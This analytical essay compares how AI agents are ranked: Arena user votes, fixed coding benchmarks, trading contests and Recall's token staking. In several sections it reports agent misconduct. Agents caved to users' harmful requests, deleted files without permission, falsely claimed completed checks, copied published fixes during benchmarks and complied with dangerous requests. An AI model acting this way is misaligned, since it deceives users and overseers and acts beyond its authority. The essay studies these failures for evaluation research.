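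The four remaining signals have equal weight but not necessarily equal influence. If models differ by 40 points on Task Completion and by 4 on Bash Reliability, the order in the headline table will mostly follow Task Completion. Net improvement is also hard to interpret because it averages approval clicks, remarks, corrections and command failures. A score of +20% does not mean that a model completes 20% more jobs.

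By 13 August, Arena (2026) had collected 1,793,983 sessions on 49 models, an average of about 36,600 per model. If every session ended in a yes-or-no verdict, the margin of error on a model's approval rate would be about half a percentage point. The two leading models in late November had margins several times wider. They were newer and had fewer sessions, many of which probably ended without a verdict.

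Claude Opus 5 led the August table with +12.19%, less than half of Claude Fable 5.2's leading score in late November. The two scores are not comparable because Arena redefined the signals between those dates and the average model also changed, though some of the difference may be progress.

The ranking also covers less than its name suggests, because it compares only models running inside Arena's own harness. Arena designed causal tracing to separate the effects of the model, the tools and the rest of the harness, but so far it has varied only the main model. The bakery owner therefore can't use the table to choose between Claude Code and a rival product built on the same model.

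### Who gives a verdict

Randomisation balances the jobs that reach each model, but not what happens afterwards. Users decide for themselves whether to click a button to give a verdict, and that decision can depend on the agent.

Suppose agents A and B each build 1,000 websites and each gets 700 of them right. One in five of A's users votes, whether satisfied or not, which makes 140 approvals and 60 disapprovals, an approval rate of 70%. B ends every job with a cheerful request for approval. Of its satisfied users, 30% vote, but only 10% of its dissatisfied users do, because the rest leave without voting. That makes 210 approvals and 30 disapprovals, an approval rate of 87.5%, which is 17.5 points higher than A's for work of the same quality.

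More sessions would only make this false lead look more certain. Arena's method, published in June, weights sessions by their age and probability of assignment, but not by how likely the user was to respond. Publishing the share of sessions with a verdict for each model would help a little, but in this example the shares differ only slightly (20% for A and 24% for B) even though the bias is large. It would be better to choose some sessions at random, press those users for an answer, and compare their verdicts with the voluntary ones.

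The first version of Steerability had a similar flaw because it counted only sessions in which a user had corrected the agent. Suppose one model makes mistakes in 40 of 100 jobs and repairs 30 of them, while another makes mistakes in 5 and repairs 3. The first scores 75% and the second 60%, although the first leaves ten jobs broken and the second leaves two. Arena observed that the newest models needed fewer corrections and that the old score did not reflect this, so since 30 September the signal has also covered turns without corrections.

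A smaller bias remains in the random assignment itself, because Arena may switch to another model partway through a session if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This is good for the user, but it can take a weak model out of its worst sessions. Both ways of scoring these sessions would favor models that break down often. Crediting the whole session to the first model gives it credit for its replacement's work, and dropping the session leaves some of the first model's failures uncounted.

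### Pleasing the user still pays

Three of the four signals in the November index depend on the user's reaction. The fourth, Bash Reliability, measures how cleanly an agent works on the command line rather than whether the finished site takes orders.

Steerability scores can mislead because users can be wrong. Suppose the bakery owner tells the agent to store card numbers in a spreadsheet. A good agent would object, but one that obeys will probably get a satisfied reply, which counts as a success. Arena has seen agents give way like this. It reports that agents that push back usually only sound firm and rarely hold their ground under further pressure, which it calls "bluster". Training agents to score well on Steerability could easily make the habit worse.

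In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Although ChatGPT is not a voting platform, these clicks were similar to those Arena collects for Task Completion.

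Still, users of agents have more to go on than people who compare two chat answers. They try to use what the agent made, and a program that crashes will annoy them however politely the agent presents it. Over a long session, they notice some of the errors and complain about them or correct them. Their verdict should therefore follow correctness more closely when faults show up quickly than when they stay hidden until after the session, as a security hole in the order form might.

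### Failures that users may miss

Arena's own evidence on hidden faults comes from the Arena Alignment Index, which it launched on 8 October 2026. The index measures three kinds of failure in real agent sessions. Arena defines them as follows:

- Unauthorised action: the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- False attribution: the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
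- Deceptive completion: the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

The invented test orders are close to the last of these, and would be a clear example of it if testing the form was part of the job. Checking the trace is a much better way to catch them than asking the owner. If the agent says it placed five orders, the trace should contain five attempts to place an order.

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model if Arena divided them evenly. At that sample size, a 2% failure rate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is small enough to separate careful models from careless ones but too large to rank the best few. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Arena still found that leading models deleted files without permission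 and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

These failures do not count directly towards the main agent index. An agent that bluffs loses points only if the user notices and reacts, or if it also makes mistakes on the command line. This doesn't mean that popular agents are usually dishonest. Opus 5.5, for example, did well on the Alignment Index and was second in the main agent table in late November. Arena has data on both approval and deception, so it could calculate how often users approved sessions in which an agent deceived them, which would be more informative.

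For some failures, users would rate an agent higher for failing. Someone who asks an agent to write a scam will be pleased with the agent that does it. Arena left users' verdicts out when it ranked agents by safety in December 2026, as the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models judged whether the agent had helped. On average the agents complied in about 15% of the runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases the agent ended with a refusal but had already taken some action, which a judge who read only the final message would have missed.

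### Automatic judges trained on votes

Votes take weeks to accumulate, so Arena also predicts them. Since July 2026, it has used AutoEval scores to rate new models while it waits for human votes. The scores come from reward models, AI systems that read a request and an answer and estimate, as a number, how much people would like the answer. Arena built these reward models from millions of its users' preferences. Developers usually train a reward model by showing it pairs of answers that people have voted on and adjusting it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number.

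A reward model that predicts votes perfectly also reproduces the voters' mistakes. If voters prefer long answers or pointless citations, the model will score answers with those features higher. Checking its scores against later votes can show that it predicts what voters prefer, but not that they prefer correct answers. A reward model can also be a worse judge than the voters. The bakery owner may eventually find the broken order form, but a reward model given only the text of the agent's report cannot.

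Developers can use such judges to train models as well as to rank them. In October 2026 Arena described a method that combined 5 million of its votes with written criteria to train image generators. The method moved one model, FLUX.2-dev, up to second place in the live ranking, which shows that training on votes can help a model win more of them. Winning votes may be nearly all that matters for pictures, which have few hidden parts, but websites have many parts that a voter doesn't see.

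General-purpose language models used as judges have biases of their own. Arena found in September 2026 that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. A judge that clicks through a website's order form as a customer would at least has access to the right evidence. When Arena trained a model only on such a judge's verdicts, the model gained 50 points on Arena's scale, enough to raise its share of the votes from 50% to 57%. If those points reflect real users' choices, people notice when an application works better, even though nobody trained the model to please them.

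## Open competitions and fixed benchmarks compared

The main advantage of a fixed benchmark over a vote is that it can catch faults people might overlook. For example, a program that places an order on the bakery's website will find a broken form that a customer might miss. The main weakness of a fixed benchmark is that the tasks exist before the test begins, so an agent may already know the answers. Arena's users bring their own requests, and a trading contest uses prices that nobody knows yet, so neither has an answer key that could leak.

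| Property | Fixed benchmark | User votes | Live trading contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Common when tasks are public | No answer key, though models can learn voters' tastes | Future prices cannot leak |
| Saturation | Often within a year | No top score | No top score |
| Coverage | Whatever designers can check, mostly code | Whatever users bring | Trading |
| Repeatability | Good for public tasks, poor for private ones | Poor | None, since a market never repeats |
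| Cost | High to write, moderate to run | Unpaid judges, but the platform pays for the models | Cheap to judge |
| Separating close rivals | Hundreds of tasks | Thousands of votes | Years of trading |
| Explaining a failure | Good if the tests are sound | Poor without the trace | Poor without the trace |

### Leaked answers

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public Python projects that human programmers had already solved. An agent receives the old code and a description of the problem, and passes if hidden tests accept its changes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every leading model it examined could recall parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a human programmer's fix, including the line numbers,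 from the task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

Recall of this kind proves a leak but doesn't show how many points it is worth. One way to estimate that is to change the tasks slightly and run the same agents again. Lo and Lo did this in MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison:

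| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Some of the drop may occur only because the altered tasks are harder. It may also come from training on similar problems without seeing the original ones, which is how the researchers interpret it.

They found more direct signs of memorization in Terminal-Bench 4.0. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. They also asked the model to list its instructions for a task that called for a Bach-style harmony, and it included four vocal ranges that the instructions never mentioned. This example is weaker than it looks, since any music textbook gives vocal ranges. An earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence. They edited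 a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the hidden rule.

Answers can also leak during the test itself. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports Jain's audit of agent traces for the coding company Cursor. On SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from looking up the published fix. Scores fell sharply when Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access. An agent could still remember an answer despite these precautions.

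A model can memorize benchmark answers before anyone trains it to act as an agent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested four base models, the raw text predictors from which developers build assistants and agents. After answering one question from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the following questions with their official solutions, including a typo. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the set. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong on 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. That correction is too harsh, because a model could have solved some leaked items without having memorized them, but two of the other models lost only about 1.5 points each under the same correction.

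### Saturation and broken tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so high that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. DeepSWE seems to be saturating too. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* put the best model at 70% in May 2026, and about six months later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8%, although on a subset of the tasks and in a different harness.

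Broken tasks make high scores difficult to interpret. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole set, so an agent without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, and further progress would have depended increasingly on remembering or guessing what the faulty tests required.

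OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete work pass, and others require details that the description leaves out. If the estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks.

Bradley-Terry scores and trading returns have no maximum, so neither can saturate in this way. But an arena can still become worse at telling agents apart. Once every agent builds a decent bakery website, the sites will differ less in quality, and more of the users' votes will depend on taste.

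### How far private and renewed tests help

Designers have responded by writing new tasks and keeping them secret. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE limits leaks by using 113 tasks written from scratch, never adding the solutions to the public projects, and giving agents no internet access. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 39% of SWE-bench Pro and none of DeepSWE. DeepSWE's tasks were also harder, so leaks may not explain all of the 39-point difference.

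Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, goes further by withholding 76 of 100 tasks written by practising engineers. His graders also have to pass tests. They must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to unchanged code, and for nearly half the tasks they must correctly sort extra solutions, some of them lazy or deliberately deceptive. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from licensed private company code, in areas such as billing and tax. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving 38.8%, while the same generation of models scored far higher on older tests.

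Renewal can also restore a benchmark's power to separate agents. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for the same models on the old and new versions of its coding test:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

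The gap between the first and last of these models grew from 7.6 to 21.2 points. Cognition made the tasks larger and the grading stricter, so the lower scores are not evidence of a leak in the old version.

Better tests matter as much as fresh tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a language model to write plausible but wrong solutions to the SWE-bench Verified tasks, then wrote extra tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests for half the tasks. With the new tests, the top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, the leader fell to fifth, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, as some of the old ones were, but the size of the change suggests that many solutions that had passed did not work.

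Private test sets are a good reply to the claim that leaks have made fixed benchmarks useless, but they are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could find the faults in the SWE-bench tasks because the tasks were public, and nobody outside can audit a private set in the same way. Private tasks are also not fully secret, since a model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive them there. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes, as a partial remedy, that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its leakage checks, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A private benchmark could publish most of this without revealing the tasks.

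### Real jobs and the Remote Labor Index

All the agent benchmarks above test programming or command-line work, largely because a program can check the result. On Arena, less than a fifth of agent tasks involve writing code. SWE-bench scores are therefore of little use to a bakery owner who wants an agent to make a logo, a price list and a short video.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of work by combining features of both methods. It uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. Every agent gets the same brief and files, as in a fixed benchmark, but people judge the results, as in an arena. They decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as what the human professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)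 reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points, so Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be noise. The two Claude models rank in the same order in Arena's agent table. The professional's work gives the index a fixed standard, which a vote between two agents lacks, since the better of two websites may still be one that no client would pay for. But the index's projects can leak and saturate like those of any fixed benchmark, and each new agent needs another round of human judging, as it does with voting. Judges, like voters, will also pass work whose hidden faults they miss.

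### Repeatability, cost and close rivals

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but the score depends on the computers as well as the agent, so results may differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the computing setup could shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the leaders. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, adds that developers often publish scores with little information about the harness, prompts or tools. On published figures alone, he writes, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would appear to beat GPT-6 at programming, with Fable 5.1 far behind.

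Votes are even harder to repeat, because the next thousand users will bring different requests and tastes. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 arena voters. The correlation between a voter's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The figure is this low partly because one person's votes are a small sample, and fitting many scores to them produces mostly noise. When the rankings used Elo instead, the average correlation was 0.43. The overall ranking may still be a poor guide for any one user, even if a second crowd would reproduce it.

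Running a benchmark is fairly cheap. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* gives the cost of one run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 as $49.80 for Kimi K3 in Cline's own harness and $552 for Claude Fable 5. These figures come from a company promoting its harness, but they show the rough scale of the cost. Writing and checking tasks costs much more, whereas an arena's judges are unpaid. In OpenAI's review of 138 tasks, at least six engineers checked each one. That took more than 800 reviews and covered little more than a quarter of the benchmark under review.

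Benchmarks of ordinary size are poor at distinguishing models of similar ability. Pigott ran each of seven models five times on his 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. More runs would help less than more tasks, because some tasks suit one model better than the other. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on their average difference over 100 tasks is about 6 points, however many times each task is repeated. Reducing it to 3.6 points, the gap between these two models, would take about 270 tasks. An arena can collect thousands of votes, each usually on a new request, so it is better at detecting small differences in what users prefer, though these may not be differences in how well the agents work.

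### Finding out why an agent failed

A failed test can show which part of a job went wrong. If a script checks a bakery website's menu, opening hours and order form separately, the developer learns which one is broken. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) describes how its benchmark reveals agents that leave out requirements or test their changes badly. A vote records only that somebody preferred another site, and a trading loss could come from a bad strategy or just a bad week. Arena's signals and traces help, but someone still has to work out what the agent should have done.

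Failed tests can mislead too. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of 98 milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark had a test that depended on a name or file path the agent could not infer. Parts of the work with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. A developer who read those failures as poor programming would try to fix the wrong thing. The overall ranking hardly changed when Ding removed the affected tests, so a benchmark can rank agents well and still mislead developers about why the agents failed.

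### How far votes and benchmarks agree

Most of the evidence on whether benchmarks and votes agree concerns chat models, not agents. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared average benchmark skill with Arena ratings for 13 models and found a correlation of 0.73. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model. They rated the assistants on benchmarks and by blind votes, and also found a correlation of 0.73. Neither figure is precise, because the samples are so small. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

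Agreement is closer when a benchmark imitates the vote. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found a correlation of 0.905 between Arena's and Arena-Hard's rankings of 23 models. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended requests. All the automatic benchmarks of this kind agreed with Arena less well than their developers had reported at release. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found much weaker agreement for rankings by an AI judge, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.48. At that value, about 74% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, since any two methods agree more easily about models that differ widely in quality.

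In *RSI Arena*, WildBench, which uses an AI judge to mark responses to open-ended requests, matched the human ratings best, with a correlation of 0.95. Scores on competition mathematics showed no correlation with the ratings, and the assistant with the best score on the AIME mathematics contest came eighth of ten in the votes. This would be expected if few visitors ask for competition mathematics, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* gives a similar explanation for the skills on which it found little agreement. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that voters are bad judges of mathematics.

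Length is another cause. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round of *RSI Arena*. The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and three more days to train them. Eight of the ten assistants did better against a reference model in the votes, even after a correction for length and formatting, but their benchmark scores barely changed. The correlation between the changes in votes and in benchmark scores was −0.19, which for ten models is indistinguishable from zero. The assistant with the biggest gain in votes had gone from a typical answer of 61 tokens to one of 508. Since 61 tokens is only a few sentences, some of that growth was probably a real improvement.

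Sometimes a benchmark score drops because of a flaw in the scoring. One assistant lost 18 points of benchmark progress in the second round, mostly because its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could parse, although a person would have understood many of them.

There is little evidence about agents. *DR-Arena* (2026) compared votes on search systems with two fixed benchmarks for research agents and found negative correlations, so the systems that users preferred tended to do worse on the tests. It covered only six systems, and one or two unusual ones could produce that result. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for Arena's agent table, which is only months old.

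### Luck in short trading contests

A trading contest avoids both leaked answers and voters' tastes, but luck affects it far more. Investors often measure a trader's skill by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility (the typical size of the swings in that return). Suppose agent A has a Sharpe ratio of S and agent B has no skill, and both have the same volatility σ. Over T years, A's expected lead is S × σ × T. If the two agents' returns are independent, the standard deviation of that lead is σ × √(2T), because both agents' luck contributes to it. The chance that A finishes ahead is therefore:

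P(A beats B) = Φ(S × √(T/2))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal distribution. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most professional investors would be glad to sustain, the results are:

| Length of contest | Chance of beating one unskilled rival | Chance of winning against nine unskilled rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 54% | 12% |
| 30 days | 58% | 15% |
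| One year | 76% | 34% |
| Five years | 94% | 74% |
| Luck alone | 50% | 10% |

Recall's *Competitions* describes two simulated trading contests, AlphaWave and ETH v. SOL, which each lasted one week. In *How Open Arenas Bring Trust to AI Selection*, Recall's Michael Sena counts 15 trading contests and more than 150 agents, or about ten agents per contest if each entered only once. The first row of the table therefore fits Recall's early contests quite well, and winning such a contest is almost no evidence of skill. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest that gave six language models $10,000 each to trade for 17 days. Against five unskilled rivals, a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have won about 22% of the time, compared with 17% for a model with no skill.

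These figures depend on the assumptions. Agents that hold the same coins rise and fall together, so much of their shared luck cancels out when they are compared. If their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the skilled agent would win 62% of one-week duels. An exceptional agent with a Sharpe ratio of 3 would also win about 62%, even with independent returns. Making more trades in a week, as with Sena's 150,000, helps only if it gives the agent a higher Sharpe ratio.

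Unequal volatility makes the problem worse. When only the final portfolio value counts, as in Recall's simulated contests, a prize for first place rewards large bets. In a one-week contest against nine unskilled agents with ordinary volatility, an unskilled agent with twice that volatility would win about 24% of the time, double the chance of the skilled agent in the table.

Recall's contests with real funds score each agent by dividing its annualised return by its largest fall, which discourages wild bets. But Recall caps the score of an agent with no fall at 100. In Recall's own worked example, an agent that gains 50% in 30 days after a fall of 20% scores 112.75, which ranks it above an agent that makes the same gain with no fall. That score is also miscalculated, because by Recall's formula a 50% gain in 30 days is about 13,800% a year, not 2,255%. The score should be about 689. Annualising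 a short run of luck produces enormous numbers, and Recall scores agents that join late only on the days they traded.

### Is open competition "ungameable"?

In a post introducing its ranking system, Recall calls benchmarks "gameable" because developers train models to memorise public solutions, and claims that its own design is ungameable. Public benchmarks do have this weakness. Trading competitions avoid it because they depend on future events, and no agent can memorise next week's prices. But most of Recall's ten skill markets are not about trading. According to its *Competitions* page, agents receive a standard set of prompts and are scored on objective metrics. For a skill such as JavaScript coding, that is a fixed benchmark, and its prompts can leak unless Recall keeps them secret and replaces them.

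A developer who controls two trading agents can also exploit luck by having one bet heavily that a coin will rise and the other that it will fall. If the coin moves far enough, one agent will finish near the top, and the developer can advertise that one. Risking real capital does not prevent this when the prize or publicity is worth more than the loss, and agents in Recall's simulated contests risk no capital of their own.

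Recall acknowledges that one win proves little, and its ranking has a separate measure of certainty that rises as an agent competes more often. Repeated contests help, but slowly. After 15 one-week contests, the skilled agent would be ahead of an unskilled rival only about 65% of the time. Certainty also rises when people stake more tokens on an agent, which is justified only if the stakers know something the results don't show. If they stake on an agent because it won last week, the ranking counts that win, and any luck behind it, twice.

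## Staking tokens on agents when a contest settles the result

Stakes can improve a ranking only if stakers know something about the agents and gain by acting on it. Recall rewards stakers with prizes for backing successful agents. The Recall Foundation has begun to wind down, according to a headline on CoinGecko's *RECALL Price*, but Recall's rules are still a useful example because it published them in detail.

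### How boost earns a reward

According to Recall, a user stakes RECALL tokens by locking them up for one to twelve months. Each staked token gives the user one unit of boost in every contest, regardless of the lock's length, and the user divides this boost among agents. Unspent boost expires when the contest ends, but the same tokens provide new boost for the next one. In an example from Recall's *Staking & boosting*, a user with 100 staked tokens gets 100 boost for a simulated trading contest one week and another 100 for a live trading contest the next.

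Each contest has one prize pool for the agents and another for their backers. Under the rules in Recall's *Competition rewards*, half the backers' pool goes to people who boosted the winner, a quarter to those who boosted the runner-up, an eighth to those who boosted the third agent, and so on. With a pool of 1,000 RECALL, the top ten places are worth 500, 250, 125, 63, 31, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If two agents tie for first, the backers of each get 37.5% of the pool, the average of the top two prizes.

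Backers of the same agent share its prize in proportion to their boost. If the prize is 500 RECALL and three users put 30, 50 and 20 boost on the winner, they receive 150, 250 and 100 RECALL, or 5 RECALL per unit of boost. If the winner had attracted 1,000 boost, the same prize would pay only 0.5 RECALL per unit. Recall therefore tells users that an underdog can pay more per unit than a favourite.

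### What the stakes forecast

Racetracks use a similar system, the parimutuel pool. Everyone who backed the winning horse shares the pool in proportion to their bets, so a horse pays less as more people back it. On Recall, losing backers keep their stakes, so the prize can't come from them, but it is divided in the same way.

Let w_k be the share of the pool for place k. The share that agent i can expect is:

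e_i = Σₖ w_k × P(agent i finishes in place k)

If the pool holds R tokens and agent i has a total of B_i boost, each unit on that agent earns on average:

expected reward per unit = R × e_i / B_i

Now suppose that there are many small backers, that they agree about the agents' chances, and that they care only about their average reward. If one agent pays more per unit than the others, backers will move boost to it, and its return will fall. They stop moving boost when every agent pays the same. With B units of boost in the whole contest, that happens when:

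B_i / B = e_i

An agent's share of the boost is then equal to its expected share of the prize pool.

A hypothetical trading contest has ten agents, 10,000 boost and a pool of 1,000 RECALL. Agent A puts all its money on one coin, and finishes first in half of its contests and last in the other half. Agent B always finishes second. Agent C finishes first when A finishes last, and third when A wins.

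| Agent | Chance of winning | Expected prize for its backers | Boost at which returns are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | about 250 RECALL | about 2,500 |
| B | 0% | 250 RECALL | 2,500 |
| C | 50% | about 313 RECALL | about 3,130 |
| The other seven together | 0% | about 187 RECALL | about 1,870 |

Every agent now pays 0.1 RECALL per unit of boost on average. A and B have the same boost, although A wins half the contests and B never wins. A also comes last half the time, which anyone choosing an agent to manage their savings would want to know, but the boost totals don't show it. If Recall paid only for first place, A and C would each have half the boost and B would have none, even though all three traded as before.

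Boost is therefore a forecast of how an agent will place against particular rivals under a particular prize schedule, not a measure of its quality. The same agent would attract less boost if stronger agents entered. Where luck decides most of the order, as in a one-week trading contest, well-informed backers would spread their boost almost evenly.

### Large holders, caution and ignorance

The result depends on backers being small. A large holder who puts more boost on an agent dilutes the boost already there, including their own, and so stops before the totals match the correct forecast. Suppose only two agents, A and B, can win prizes. Small backers have put 5,000 boost on each, but a large holder knows that A's expected share of the pool is 80%. The holder earns most by bringing the totals to the ratio √(0.8 × 5,000) to √(0.2 × 5,000), or two to one. With 20,000 boost, the holder puts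 15,000 on A and 5,000 on B, and A ends with 67% of the total. If many small backers with the same knowledge had held those 20,000 units instead, they would have brought A to 80%.

A large holder's mistake does more damage than a small holder's, because others may not have enough boost to correct it. Recall probably has large holders, since it allotted 21% of its tokens to founders and 29% to early investors (Recall, 2025). Those figures don't measure how many of the tokens their owners staked.

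Backers' caution about risk also changes the forecast. In the trading example, a unit of boost on B always earns 0.1 RECALL, while a unit on A earns about 0.2 half the time and almost nothing otherwise. If backers wanted 25% more from A on average to make up for the risk, A's boost would settle at four-fifths of B's. The effect is probably small on Recall, because backers can spread their boost over several agents, as Recall advises, and over many contests, and they don't lose the stake when an agent fails.

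Stakes placed out of ignorance are harder to correct. Suppose half the 10,000 boost in the trading contest belongs to people who know nothing about the agents and spread it evenly over all ten. They put 3,500 on the seven weak agents, which deserve only 1,870. Informed backers then put all 5,000 of their units on A, B and C, where each unit earns 0.125 RECALL. But they can't reduce the total on the weak agents, because Recall has no way to bet against an agent. The weak agents therefore end with 35% of the boost instead of 19%.

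Recall planned to fix this by adding "two-sided" positions in a later version, which would let users profit when an overrated agent fell in the ranking. Informed users could then push a forecast down as well as up.

The uninformed half still earn about 0.075 RECALL per unit in this example. They could earn more, still knowing nothing about the agents, by dividing their boost in the same proportions as everyone else. A user who does this with 1% of all boost will own 1% of the boost on every agent and collect 1% of the pool whoever wins. That user receives an average reward without making a forecast or taking any risk on the contest.

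### Is this "skin in the game"?

Recall's claim to be ungameable depends on stakers having capital at risk, which it calls "economic skin in the game". But Recall tells users that they "do not spend or lose" the tokens they stake. According to its FAQ, the penalty for backing an agent that does badly is earning no reward from it. Users get their stake back when the lock ends, however the agent performs.

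A bet that can be lost works differently. Suppose the 10,000 tokens in the trading contest were bets, and the organiser divided them among the backers by the same percentages. A user with 100 tokens on agent A would end with roughly these amounts:

| Type of stake | A finishes first | A finishes last |
|---|---|---|
| Recall's refundable stake | 120 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bet that can be lost | 200 tokens | 0 tokens |

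Recall could reasonably reply that missing a reward is a real cost, so a user who wants the extra 20 tokens has a reason to choose carefully. If the prize pool were ten times as large, the gap between a right and a wrong choice would be 200 tokens, the same as for the bet. A large enough prize can make people think hard even if they can't lose their stake. Refundable stakes may also attract knowledgeable people who dislike gambling.

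The two systems differ more in who takes part. Someone who knows no more than the crowd can expect only to break even on a parimutuel bet, and to lose money if the organiser takes a fee, so they have a reason to stay out. On Recall, the same person has a reason to boost in every contest, since any agent in the top ten earns something. Recall encourages this by telling users to spend all their boost every time. If users do so, the amount they stake shows how many tokens they own rather than how confident they are.

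A refundable stake is also weak protection against people, such as an agent's owner, who want the agent to rank highly for their own reasons. In the trading example, someone who put 1,000 boost on an agent certain to come last would forgo about 100 RECALL, while they would lose 1,000 on a non-refundable bet of the same size. They could then reuse the refunded stake in the next contest.

Stakers do risk a fall in the token's price. CoinCheckup lists a peak of $0.8273 on 15 October 2025 and a low of $0.0836 on 1 December, a drop of 90% in less than seven weeks. Careful voting did almost nothing to protect stakers from this loss. A user who locked up 1,000 tokens at the peak would have seen their value fall from $827 to $84, whether the user had backed the winner or the worst agent in every contest.

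The risk that bad rankings will eventually lower the token's price gives each staker very little reason to vote carefully. A user with a thousandth of the tokens bears only a thousandth of the damage from a careless vote.

Recall's earlier design, AgentRank, included "graduated slashing", in which people who backed the wrong agents would lose part of their stake. In August 2025, *Recall*, a report for the crypto research firm Four Pillars (Eren, 2025), still described penalties for poor judgement. The boost rules have no such penalties. Slashing would have made the phrase "skin in the game" accurate and made it costly to boost a bad agent on purpose. But in brief trading contests, it would mostly have taken tokens from people who had bad luck.

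### Why boosting early pays

In some contests boost loses value with time. Recall's formula is:

effective boost = boost × 0.5^(day − 1)

At Recall's usual rate of 0.5, a user's 100 boost counts as 100 on the first day, 50 on the second, 25 on the third and about 1.6 on the seventh. Recall can choose a different rate.

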